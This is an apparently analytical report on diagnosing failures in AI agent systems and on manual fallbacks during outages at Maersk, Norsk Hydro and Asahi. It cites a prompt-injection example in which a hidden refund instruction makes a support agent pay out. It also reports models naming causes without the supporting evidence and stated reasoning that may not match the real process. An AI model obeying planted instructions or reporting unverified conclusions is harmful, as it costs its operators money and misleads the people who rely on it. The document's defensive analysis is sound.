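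Nine substances are too few to show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable. The vote would clearly have protected a company that had unknowingly chosen Qwen. But the program that combines the answers is a single point of failure. The researchers estimate that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

For important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend ordinary rules that people write in advance. One of their examples is a program that compares each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received to catch duplicates that an AI agent has missed. Such a program shares none of the agents' training, but it can still share their data. A rule that compares an order with the agent's own forecast would have approved the materials for 105,000 units, so the rule has to read past sales directly from the company's records.

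A rule catches only the errors its writers anticipated. If an agent misread 10,500 units as 105,000, a limit of three times normal sales would stop the order, but it would not stop one for 15,000. A different model that rereads the original chart might catch that smaller error, even if its check is worth less than a full second opinion.

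## Finding the step that caused a failure

When a bad order gets past every check, engineers have to find the step that produced it, or the same mistake may happen again the next day. AI can help with the search but is still unreliable. In one of the stronger results of 2026, a method built on a language model found the right step in 53% of failed runs. The evidence in this section comes from experiments, some on AI agents and some on the records of conventional cloud software.

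### What a diagnosis needs

Engineers first need complete records of what each program received, what it did and which version was running. Many AI agent logs record only the agents' output. In the example of the misread chart, such a log would show a forecast of 105,000 units but not the chart behind it, so an engineer could not tell a misreading from a real surge in demand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that the record should show what each step was responsible for. Engineers should not blame a checker for missing the error if nobody had asked it to verify the forecast.

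An agent's version includes its model, its instructions, its tools and the data it can look up, and any of these can change without the others. According to *OOM-RL II* (2026), an analyst who can't link an outcome to the exact procedure, data and action behind it may be studying the wrong system.

Agents often write out their reasons, but Pan and colleagues warn that a language model's stated reasoning may not match the process that led to its answer, even when the answer is correct. Suppose an agent writes that it ordered extra water because of a heatwave. An engineer can test this by removing the weather forecast from the agent's input and running the agent again. If the order stays the same, the heatwave was probably not the reason.

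The records also need start and finish times from a common clock. Suppose a stock agent starts reserving the last pallet of shampoo for one shop at 09:00 and finishes at 09:10. At 09:02 a sales agent promises the same pallet to another shop without checking for reservations, finishing at 09:03. In a log sorted by finishing time, the stock agent comes last and appears to have taken a pallet already promised to another shop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns of this kind of mistake, which is easy to make when several agents work in parallel.

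Replaying events is much easier with conventional software. NATS's processor shut down every time it received the same flight plan, so one successful run without that plan would have identified the trigger. AI agents can act differently each time. As Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReCast*, the same system can produce very different records for the same task. A successful rerun may therefore be luck:

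chance that *n* reruns all succeed if the correction did nothing = (1 − *f*)^*n*

Here *f* is the share of runs that fail without the correction. The table shows how many successful reruns in a row an engineer needs before that chance falls below 5%.

| Share of runs that fail without the correction | Successful reruns needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

A fault that appears in one run out of a hundred is the hardest of these to diagnose and the most likely to be missed in testing.

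To rerun a system from the middle, engineers need checkpoints, which are saved copies of its state. *DoVer* (2025) uses them to change a suspected step and let the agents continue from there. *DoVer* reports that adding checkpoints to existing agent systems took considerable work, and it predicts extra work where agents don't take turns or where engineers can't see inside the system. In logistics, part of the state is physical, and restoring a checkpoint can't undo changes such as a truck's departure.

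Replays let engineers test what would have happened if a step had gone differently. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, makes the payment and writes a confirmation. The payment is the visible mistake, but it carried out a decision made in the previous step. Changing that decision or blocking the payment would have saved the money, so researchers usually look for the root cause, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

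Some studies use a different definition. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching the error and missed it, they blame that agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the step where the error began from the step whose correction would have saved the run. If the manufacturer had assigned an agent to check the forecast of 105,000 units and it had missed the error, researchers could blame either agent, depending on their definition, but the company would probably want to fix both.

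### The Who&When experiments

Failure attribution means working out which agent, and which of its steps, caused a group of agents to fail. Much of the research on it uses a dataset called Who&When. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset, which contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent systems. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, for example by searching the web. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, whose five agents produced logs of up to 130 steps.

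Three experts divided up the logs and recorded which agent caused each failure, at which step it went wrong, and why. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion, then checked each other's work. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Some labels may be wrong because the experts relied on reading and discussion and did not correct the steps and rerun the agents.

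Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the fault. The figures below are averages over the short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the agents' question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choose the half of the log that contains the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |
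| Guess at random | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The two best-known results, 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step that caused it, come from different methods. The best step result was only slightly better than guessing. Reading the whole log helped GPT-4o compare the agents but made it harder to locate one step among many.

Accuracy fell as the logs grew, and the three methods almost never found the faulty step in logs with more than 90 steps. A wrong answer can also send an engineer to the wrong part of the log. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small Qwen model, many guesses on the long logs were more than 30 steps from the fault.

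The methods were more useful for analyzing many failures together than for diagnosing a single one. In Magentic-One, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company could use them to learn which of its agents needs attention, even if it can't trust the diagnosis of any one bad order.

### Newer models and methods

Newer systems do much better than the 14% that some papers from 2026 still give as the state of the art. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the differences between the five models may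 be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models contain more information about the fault than appears in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on the numbers a small Qwen model computes internally while processing a log. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% at best for the model's own answers. This could make diagnosis cheaper, but a company would need labelled failures to train the classifier and access to the model's internal numbers, which suppliers of closed models don't normally provide.

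*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scored highest among these studies on all 184 Who&When logs. Its method has a language model map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

In one log, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A web-browsing agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, an assistant compared the lists at step 16, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The assistant had left out *Demon Slayer*, which was in the ranking from step 12, and the method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

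| Test | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, five recent models | Who&When, short logs | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five recent models | Who&When, long logs | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When, all 184 logs | 72% | 53% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When Pro, 300 logs | 85% | 80% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 220 other failures | 66% | 30% |

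The mapping mainly makes the answer more precise. GLM-5.2 found the exact step 18% of the time when it simply read the whole log and 53% of the time with the full method. But it came within three steps of the fault 68% of the time by reading the log and 72% with the full method. An engineer who planned to read the surrounding steps anyway would gain little from the full method. The wider target also inflates both scores, because three steps on either side cover most of a nine-step log.

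The 80% on Who&When Pro is only 10 points above the score from simply reading the whole log. Researchers deliberately caused the failures in this dataset by adding an instruction that makes an agent go wrong at a chosen step, then letting the run continue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that such errors can leave clues that would be missing from a real failure. It tested a simple classifier that looked only at the words in one step at a time, so it could not compare a claim with earlier evidence. The classifier still found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs in two of the dataset's agent systems.

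Xu and Gao also trained language models on the labels from one of these systems. The models scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary task-related text after the error. In another dataset called AFTraj, a word-based classifier found 66% of the artificial errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the artificial errors and 55% of the natural ones.

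Deng and colleagues used general-purpose models, and Xu and Gao found that such models rely much less on these clues. The 80% that Deng and colleagues reported may therefore reflect real diagnosis of easier faults. For a company whose agents fail on their own, the 53% on natural failures is still the better guide.

Better records also help. Chen and colleagues compared diagnoses of the same failures with and without the agents' inputs and a description of the system. The diagnoses identified the correct step in 30% of cases with this information and 17% without it. Letting the diagnosing program rerun the agents raised the share only to 33%, so most of the gain came from the fuller records. Chen and colleagues also judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, even a developer could not reliably find the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

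*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that a person make the final decision about the cause and have enough evidence for a second reviewer to challenge it. Keeping these records matters when the decision determines which agent a company retrains or which supplier it bills, though it may seem excessive for a late parcel. Even at 53% accuracy, nearly half of such decisions would identify the wrong step.

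### Finding faults in large computing services

AI tools can also look for root causes in conventional software, using logs, performance measurements and traces of requests between programs. The OpenRCA test uses such records from three datasets, Market, Telecom and Bank. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), half an hour of records comes to about 2 gigabytes, far more than current models can read at once. OpenRCA's own agent therefore writes programs to search the data. In the runs observed for the study, the agent often skipped some files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found.

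That habit is risky in a cascading failure, where most anomalies are consequences of something else. During Amazon's outage in October 2025, a tool that stopped at the "insufficient capacity" errors would have identified a server shortage as the cause instead of the blank address record.

The more recent *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) contains 754 cases and 57 types of fault in two sample applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service. It replays a snapshot of each faulty system so that every model can investigate the same evidence. The best scores among eleven models were 78% for the shop and 68% for the ticket service.

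In 33% of the shop cases and 29% of the ticket cases, GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. A lucky guess counts as a success in a test, but during a real outage engineers may have to decide whether to restart a system based on that answer, with no way to look up whether it is correct.

Language models find this difficult partly because they learn mostly from text and code, while these records consist largely of numbers and machine-generated messages. *EviRCA* (2026) proposes that a conventional program first turn the raw records into short summaries, and that the language model then reason about the cause from those. This makes the task easier, but the model can't use a clue that the program left out.

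Privacy may also limit the choice of model. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) tested only open models, arguing that companies should run these tools on their own computers to protect their data. One failure it describes is long, circular speculation that hinders the analysis. A company that keeps its logs in-house may therefore have to accept a weaker diagnosis than the best published scores suggest.

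Scores are higher in *Cloud-OpsBench* than on natural agent failures, but its cases come from a known list of faults in two small applications, so the difference does not show that conventional faults are easier to diagnose. *OOM-RL II* warns against assuming the certainty of controlled tests in live systems. A diagnostic tool can also fail in the outage it is meant to explain if it runs on the same supplier's model as the agents.

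AI can already shorten the search for the step that caused a failure, especially when the records are complete and an engineer can check its suggestion quickly. None of these tests shows that AI could diagnose a large failure without people, because they cover single tasks or single computing services, and a logistics failure can involve several companies that don't share their records.

### When each company sees only its own part

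In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe how control of an AI system is often split. One company supplies the model, another hosts it, a third adds instructions and data, and a customer sets preferences. Each can usually see and change only its own part. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of these parts on each other a "cascade", whether or not anything fails.

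In one invented example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The chatbot responds accordingly, and the employer receives a formal report about what may have been a passing moment of stress. The company that runs the classifier would see only an input and a plausible result, while the employer would see the report but not how the classifier reached its decision.

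This outcome depends on the database and the classifier, so testing the model alone would miss it. Testing the finished chatbot might reveal it but would not show which part to change. An open model helps only a little, since anyone can examine the model but not the instructions, filters and data that other companies have added. Diagnosis is even harder when AI agents choose their tools during a task, because the companies involved can differ from one run to the next.

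Neumann and Singh argue conceptually and don't measure how much divided ownership harms a diagnosis. The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a rough idea of the effect, since hiding inputs and system details cut the rate of identifying the correct step by almost half, even within one system. A company investigating a failure across several firms may lack far more information.

They propose methods for tracking data as it moves between components and companies, but warn that full disclosure could help attackers, for example by revealing safety instructions to get around. For deliveries, companies could share much less. A contract could require them to use a common shipment number, record times in one time zone, and keep a copy of each agent's inputs and version for a few weeks, with access only after a serious failure.

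### Late deliveries with three possible causes

Suppose a British supermarket's trucks leave the warehouse at 07:30 one summer morning, an hour late. The supermarket uses an AI agent to order stock. A second company runs the warehouse, where another agent corrects stock records, and a haulier uses an agent to book trucks. Any of the three agents could have caused the delay.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
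|---|---|---|
| The ordering agent ordered too much | An order well above normal sales, and packing that ran late because of its size | The supermarket has the agent's inputs; the warehouse has the packing times |
| The stock agent recorded goods that were not there | Workers sent to empty shelves, and packing that ran late because of the searches | The warehouse |
| The booking agent sent the trucks too late | Finished pallets waiting on the dock before the trucks arrived | The haulier has the arrival times; the warehouse has the packing times |

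The trucks waited an hour for the last pallet. The haulier's trackers show that they arrived at 06:10 British Summer Time. The warehouse's log shows that workers finished the last pallet at 06:10 too, but it uses Coordinated Universal Time, so they finished at 07:10 British Summer Time. Loading takes 20 minutes, so anyone who missed the difference in time zones would think the drivers had wasted an hour. The corrected times rule out the booking agent as the cause of the delay.

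Both other explanations have some support. The supermarket ordered 7,000 cases instead of the usual 6,000, and workers lost ten minutes at empty shelves. The workers start at midnight and pack 1,000 cases an hour, so the warehouse can estimate what would have happened without each problem.

| Situation | Last pallet finished | Trucks leave |
|---|---|---|
| Large order and wrong stock records, as happened | 07:10 | 07:30 |
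| Usual order, wrong stock records | 06:10 | 06:30 |
| Large order, correct stock records | 07:00 | 07:20 |

If the order had been the usual size, the trucks would have left on time despite the empty shelves. The large order therefore caused the delay, and the stock errors made it ten minutes longer.

The warehouse can't tell whether the order for 7,000 cases was a mistake, because the supermarket might have been planning a promotion. The supermarket has the agent's inputs and can run the agent on them 30 times. If the agent orders about 6,000 cases in 27 runs and 7,000 in three, the extra cases probably came from its inconsistency. If it orders 7,000 every time, the supermarket can change one input at a time to find out which one affects the order. But if the supplier has changed the model since the order was placed, the supermarket is testing a different agent, and may not know this unless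 the supplier tells it.

Without shared records, each company could blame another in good faith. The haulier would know only that its trucks had waited, the warehouse that the order was large, and the supermarket that its deliveries were late. The companies' contract could also change which error counts as decisive. If it required the warehouse to query any order above 6,500 cases, then by Chen and colleagues' definition the decisive error would be the warehouse's failure to do so, even though the supermarket's agent had placed the order.

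## Companies that ran distribution by hand

A company whose software fails must still fill orders, often before anyone knows the cause. The shipping company Maersk in 2017, the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro in 2019 and the Japanese drinks group Asahi in 2025 each lost most of the software that handled their orders and deliveries, and their staff took over much of the work. All three failures began with cyberattacks on conventional software, not with AI agents, so they are relevant here only for showing what people can do when the software is gone.

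### The work that people took over

After the attack of 27 June 2017, Maersk had to take down between 1,500 and 2,000 systems, according to its staff magazine, Maersk (2017). Its ships kept sailing, and planners scheduled them with very little data. Maersk could not take bookings until employees who knew how to program built a separate system, which was running within 24 hours and took 30,000 bookings over the next couple of days. In Malaysia, containers reached the terminals without any record of where they should go next. Local staff and colleagues flown in from other offices cut the number of these containers from 7,500 to 400 in two weeks.

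Maersk's staff coordinated their manual work through WhatsApp, Gmail and Excel, often on their own phones and computers. Little of it happened on paper, so it still depended on other companies' software. An outage at a large cloud supplier could make similar tools unavailable.

Norsk Hydro isolated all its plants on 19 March 2019 and switched them to manual procedures, the company announced soon afterwards. Employees wrote the first warning notice at the head office by hand because nobody could reach a printer, according to *Ransomware taught key lessons*, a feature from the Norwegian safety regulator Havtil.

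Hydro's welded-tube factory at Lichtervelde in Belgium was ready for the attack because a sales manager who distrusted the computers printed every order on Monday mornings and kept the pages in a ring binder. When the attack came early on a Tuesday, the printout from the day before became the basis of a complete manual system, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber attack*. Havtil reports that the attack hardly affected the factory.

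Elsewhere, missing data held up deliveries even when production continued. A rival manufacturer told Argus Media that Hydro could not ship metal because it had no access to customers' order numbers and delivery addresses. A competitor may not be a reliable source, but the Belgian factory had this kind of order and delivery information in its binder.

Asahi's computers failed at about 07:00 on 29 September 2025. Four hours later the company disconnected its network to contain the damage, which shut down every system in its data centre, according to Asahi Group Holdings' *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026). The cyberattack did not directly affect the production systems, but many breweries stopped because Asahi could not process or ship orders, as Drinks Intel reported.

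Staff then took orders in person, by telephone and by fax, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The Star's *Asahi ships orders manually after cyberattack* (2025) reported that they could not receive email from outside the company. Manual ordering began on 1 October, and beer shipments resumed the next day. At first these were mostly Super Dry, Asahi's best-known beer. Asahi's soft-drinks company could ship again after four days.

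Staff also used generative AI in the manual shipping work, according to the Japanese business reporter 生田 (2026) in *〈相次ぐ不正アクセス〉アサヒのサイバー被害400億円の爪痕が暴く日本企業の｢見せかけの対策｣と｢ガバナンスの壁｣*. A company whose AI supplier had failed could not count on that help.

### How much they kept moving

At the World Economic Forum in January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said volumes had fallen by only 20%. The Hydro figures below come from Insurance Journal (2019), Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* and Claims Journal (2019). The Asahi figures come from the company's own report, Drinks Intel and an account of a press conference in the Japanese trade paper 食品新聞, *アサヒ飲料 システム障害から復旧へ社員奮闘 米女社長「ポテンシャル感じた」 今後の頑張りに期待* (2026).

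| Business | Period | Share of normal volume |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk | About ten days from 27 June 2017 | About 80% |
| Hydro, all extrusion (shaping aluminium into parts) | 21 March 2019 | 50% |
| Hydro, three main extrusion units | 28 March; 5 April | 80–85%; about 90% |
| Hydro, Building Systems | 27 March; 28 March; 5 April | 20%; 40–50%; about 75% |
| Asahi, beer and other alcoholic drinks | October 2025 | Over 90% |
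| Asahi, soft drinks | October; November; December | About 60%; mid-70s; high 70s |
| Asahi, food | October to December | About 90% |

These are the companies' own figures. Hydro counted output, while Asahi compared sales with the same period a year earlier. Hydro was restoring its computers during these weeks, so its later figures reflect both manual work and repaired software. Its other four business areas produced close to normal throughout, though with labour-intensive workarounds, according to Hydro's *Cyber attack*.

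In November 2025, Insurance Journal cited an Asahi spokesperson as saying that shipments were at just 10% of normal. That is hard to reconcile with Asahi's figures, in which soft-drink sales were at about 75% that month. Someone may have confused a fall of 10% with a fall to 10%, since beer sales had recently been a little over 90%.

Asahi's beer business seems to have struggled more as the year went on. October's preliminary sales figure was over 90%, but sales for October to December as a whole were in the low 80s. If both figures are right, November and December together came to roughly 80% or less. Electronic ordering returned in early December, but December is usually Super Dry's strongest month, with 12% of its annual volume. The manual system coped with an ordinary October, but it may have left the company short of stock or too far behind when the busiest season arrived.

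The president of Asahi Soft Drinks blamed his company's larger losses on its wide range of products, bottles and cans. Its three biggest brands make up only 40-odd per cent of sales, so concentrating on them restored little volume at first. But the number of products can't be the whole explanation. In December Asahi's food company handled 944 products, compared with 350 soft drinks and 107 alcoholic drinks, yet kept about 90 per cent of its sales.

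### Who still knew the old procedures

At Asahi Soft Drinks, employees in their fifties who had once processed orders by hand led the work. According to 食品新聞, they rebuilt the procedures step by step from memory and taught them to younger colleagues, who learned what the software had been doing. Staff stopped working remotely and met every morning, noon and evening to divide up tasks. The number of products they could ship grew with practice.

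This account comes from a company president praising his staff at a New Year press conference, but the detail about their ages is plausible. It is also a little worrying, because many of these employees will reach retirement age within about ten years.

Hydro may have had to look outside its workforce. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* cites Microsoft, which worked on the recovery, as saying that former employees who knew the older processes came back to help.

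Maersk relied less on memory. Its new booking system required people who could program. Customer service needed more people to answer questions about missing containers, so finance and sales staff helped. Two apprentices on their second day ran errands for the recovery teams. A company can therefore improvise some tasks with capable people who have never done them. Asahi's experience suggests that a complete way of taking, checking and shipping orders is harder to improvise, though neither company tested the alternative.

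### How long it took to return to normal

| | Maersk | Norsk Hydro | Asahi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the failure | 27 June 2017 | 19 March 2019 | About 07:00 on 29 September 2025 |
| Cause found | The same day for the malware | By 21 March | The same day for the attack; by 27 November for the attacker's route |
| Service restored | About two weeks later | Unknown; main extrusion units at about 90% by 5 April | 2–3 December for electronic orders; by February 2026 for delivery times |
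| Backlog cleared | Unknown; IT recovery in its final stages in August | Unknown | Full range of alcoholic drinks planned for 7 April 2026 |

Maersk's leaders gave different recovery times because they measured different things. The chief executive told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days and that business was back to normal two weeks later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). The chairman said the company relied on manual processes for ten days while it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. But some IT employees were only beginning to return to their usual jobs in August.

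To recover that quickly, teams in Maidenhead, England, worked shifts of 14 to 18 hours every day for three weeks. Fewer than half of Maersk's nearly 600 offices had a fast enough connection to download the replacement operating system, so staff bought every USB stick they could find in shops within 25 miles and posted about 300 packages around the world.

Asahi took orders by hand for about nine weeks. Delivery times returned to normal by February, and Jiji Press' *Japan's Asahi Breweries to Fully Resume Shipments in April* reported that shipments of the last alcoholic drinks would resume more than six months after the failure. Part of the delay was deliberate, because outside experts examined the systems before Asahi restored them in stages. Containing the attack, restoring systems and improving security took about two months, according to Asahi Group Holdings' *Investigation Results and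 Future Measures on Cyberattack Data Exposure* (2025). A company recovering from an ordinary software fault would not need to check every computer for an intruder.

The failures were expensive even though the companies kept most of their volume moving. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million, Hydro put its total cost at about 800 million Norwegian kroner, and Asahi's came to about ¥40 billion.

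### Morrisons and Ace Hardware

*Supply chains under (cyber) attack* (Rodríguez García and Ponce, MIT CTL, 2025) attributes two failures of warehouse software to attacks, not to automation breaking down by itself. In late 2023 an attack shut down the warehouse management system of the American retailer Ace Hardware and stopped it from fulfilling orders nationwide. In late 2024 another attack hit the cloud platform of Blue Yonder, which supplies software to the British supermarket Morrisons, and most of Morrisons' UK warehouses went back to manual processes.

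These explanations match what the companies said at the time. Blue Yonder reported ransomware, and Ace told its shop owners about a cybersecurity incident. The Blue Yonder attack also disrupted Starbucks shops in the United States, which made it a common-cause failure for Blue Yonder's customers.

Rodríguez García and Ponce conclude that one such event can bring global operations to a standstill. The Morrisons case supports this only weakly, because its warehouses kept working by hand, though it is unclear how much they shipped. United Natural Foods, a North American grocery distributor, is a clearer example. An attack in June 2025 halted its fulfilment systems for almost ten days, and the company expected to lose at least $350 million in sales.

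### Food that is present but cannot move

Alzuhair (2026), a doctoral candidate at Durham University Business School, argues in *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* that a warehouse can be full of food that nobody is allowed to use. If a digital system can't confirm a shipment, he writes, the company can't release, insure, sell or legally distribute it. Loaded trucks then wait for release codes, and within days the stock records no longer match the shelves. He says people have to intervene at about 72 hours, and may then find that the company has abolished its paper procedures and stopped training anyone to use them.

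The first half of this argument is convincing, because Asahi and Maersk both had the goods but lacked the information they needed. Asahi's breweries stopped although the attack had not directly affected their production systems, and Maersk's terminals had thousands of containers with no known destination.

The 72-hour figure has much weaker support. Alzuhair gives no source for it and presents the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction. The companies above did not wait that long either. Maersk had a replacement booking system within a day, and Asahi was taking orders by hand after two days. How long a business can wait depends mostly on its stock. A shop with one day's supply of milk needs a delivery the next day but could probably go without new rice for weeks.

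A more basic objection is that his named examples, including the 2021 attack on the meat company JBS, are cyberattacks rather than AI failures. They show that food distribution depends on software, but not that AI makes such stoppages more likely or that an AI failure would last as long.

It could well be shorter. If an ordering agent started buying ten times too much, the company could switch it off and go back to a simple order-up-to rule the same afternoon, with its other systems still running. But an attack makes it obvious that the software is unusable. If an agent had been changing stock records for a month without anyone noticing, the screens would still work but show the wrong numbers. Staff would have to count the shelves before they could trust the software or a printout from it.

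### What a working manual fallback contains

A manual fallback is a prepared way of doing the work with people, paper and telephones while the software is down. Maersk and Asahi improvised much of theirs, but their experience and Hydro's suggest what to prepare.

**Printed data.** A company probably needs at least a printed list of open orders, customers' addresses and telephone numbers, and stock locations. Somebody has to print it before the failure, as Hydro's head office found, and it has to be recent. The Belgian printout was less than a day old when the attack came, but if the failure had come on a Friday, the factory would have had a list from Monday. A list that old may be good enough for a tube factory but not for a warehouse that handles fresh food. At NATS, flight plans became too outdated to correct by hand after about two hours.

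**Authority to release goods.** Someone on every shift needs the authority to send out a truck without the software's approval. This authority needs limits, because some of the software's blocks are justified, such as those for a product recall. A company could allow a named supervisor to release goods up to a certain value if a paper record shows the batch, the safety checks and the destination. Senior managers also have to let these people decide. Asahi's chief executive deliberately avoided distracting the staff who were already shipping by hand, and the head of Maersk's service centres said his teams had stopped waiting for directions.

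**A reduced product list.** A clerk needs about as long to write an order for 50 cases as for five, so manual capacity depends mainly on the number of order lines, each of which is one product for one customer. In an invented example, a warehouse supplies 300 shops that each order 40 products a day, for a total of 12,000 lines. Its clerks can process 2,400 lines a day by hand, or eight products per shop. If those eight products make up 60% of all cases sold, the warehouse can keep 60% of its volume with a fifth of the paperwork. If sales are spread evenly across the range, it keeps only 20%. This difference explains why Asahi could recover much of its beer volume by starting with Super Dry, while concentrating on a few brands helped its soft-drinks company less.

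**Known limits.** BTW Media, in a commentary on Hydro, argues that a company should measure how many orders its fallback can handle, how many people that takes, how often they make mistakes and how long they can continue. The last of these is easy to overlook. Maersk's staff worked very long shifts for three weeks, but Asahi took orders manually for nine weeks, too long to rely on such shifts. Telephone lines can also jam, as Southwest's did. Once the software is working again, staff have to update its records before the company can rely on it, as happened at Delta.

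Rodríguez García and Ponce also recommend a second copy of the warehouse software that can run on site without the internet. This would help if a cloud supplier failed, but not if the program itself had a fault, as NATS found with its backup.

### Whether rehearsal helps

Almost everyone who writes about these failures recommends rehearsal, but there is little evidence that it works. Rodríguez García and Ponce base their advice on more than 40 interviews with experts. Leading companies told them that rehearsals should involve the people who run the warehouse as well as the IT department. This is informed opinion, and it doesn't include a comparison of companies that rehearsed with companies that did not. MIT CTL also offers to help companies build simulations for such exercises, so it has some interest in promoting them. Alzuhair calls for regular drills but cites no test of them.

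The three main cases don't establish whether rehearsing manual work helps a company recover. Lichtervelde is the best evidence that preparation helps, but the sales manager there was printing orders, not practising how to work from them. It is also a single factory, with an order book small enough to fit in a binder. Asahi's older employees had once done the work every day, which is better preparation than rehearsal. Their success shows that people can remember such skills for many years, but not that a few hours of practice a year would teach them to someone new. Asahi now plans regular recovery drills, but only another failure or a realistic exercise would show whether they work.

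Rehearsal probably helps most by exposing gaps that nobody would notice by reading the plan. A practice shift would reveal that the address list is out of date, that the printer needs the network, or that the only person allowed to release a truck is on holiday. A restart test might also have exposed the login problem that delayed NATS.

A company with many similar warehouses could measure the benefit of practising manual shifts fairly cheaply. It could choose half of them at random to run one quiet shift from paper every three months, then hold an unannounced manual shift at all of them and compare the two groups' orders per hour and mistakes. The exercise would delay some deliveries, which is presumably why few companies would volunteer. But it would measure how much each warehouse can ship by hand, which Maersk, Hydro and Asahi learned only during a real failure.

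## How long it takes to rebuild a skilled workforce

Asahi could take orders by hand because some of its employees had once done so in their jobs. A company without such people has to train new ones, which takes longer if the job is hard or few people are left to teach it. American air traffic control had to do this on a large scale after the 1981 strike, although the cause was a labour dispute rather than an automation failure. The evidence below on skill loss comes from conventional automation and an AI tool that only advises doctors, not from AI agents.

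### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

On 3 August 1981 the controllers' union, PATCO, went on strike against the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return and then dismissed those who stayed out.

Sources differ on how many air traffic controllers went on strike and were dismissed in 1981. *Air Traffic Control System*, a report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, gives about 11,400 strikers in a workforce of 17,272. The FAA's own history, *Recovery of the FAA Air Traffic Control Specialist Workforce, 1981-1992* (Broach, 1998), gives 10,438. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* puts the dismissals at 11,345, while the aviation blog Jetwhine (2026) has 11,435, which may be the same number with two digits swapped. After the dismissals, the FAA had 4,669 operational controllers.

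Supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike filled in after the system lost more than half its controllers. NTSB investigators visited 45 facilities in August and September 1981 and found that the system could still handle 75% to 83% of the airline flights scheduled before the strike. That range covers only scheduled airlines, so it leaves out private flying, which may have been cut more.

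Replacing the controllers took much longer. By March 1986 air traffic had reached record levels, but *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found fewer controllers than before the strike and far fewer fully qualified ones. Only 66% were fully qualified, against the FAA's goal of 75%. Some of this shortage didn't show in the FAA's progress reports, which counted trainees together with qualified staff. In June, GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing Issues* (1986) reported that the FAA had little chance of meeting its targets of 14,480 controllers that fiscal year and 15,000 the next.

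The FAA had plenty of applicants, but many of those it admitted did not complete their training. Between 1981 and 1992 people took its aptitude test more than 400,000 times, and Jetwhine quotes later FAA testimony that almost 28,000 entered the screening course at the agency's academy. About 70% of entrants had passed the course before the strike, but only about 60% did for most of the rebuilding. Graduates then trained on the job at a control facility. At the centres that guide high-altitude traffic, 72% of them became fully qualified, which took about three years on average and more than six for some. At airport towers and approach facilities, 84% did.

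Multiplying these rates shows that of every 100 people who entered the academy, about 43 would have qualified at a high-altitude centre, or 50 at an airport facility. The true number was somewhat higher, because some trainees who failed at one facility moved to a less demanding one and could qualify there.

The FAA also had too few instructors and too little laboratory space for the new trainees. The number entering its facilities rose from 701 in 1980, before the strike, to 3,416 in 1982. Of those who left the academy for high-altitude centres in 1982–84, 63% to 66% eventually qualified, compared with 80% to 83% in 1989–91. Broach's history suggests that later trainees did better partly because instructors had more time for each one. But the FAA also changed its selection and training in those years, so nobody can tell how much the extra attention helped.

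| | US air traffic control |
|---|---|
| Start of the failure | 3 August 1981 |
| Cause found | Known from the start |
| Service restored | 75–83% of scheduled airline capacity by September 1981; record traffic by March 1986 |
| Staffing recovered | Mid-1992, according to the FAA |

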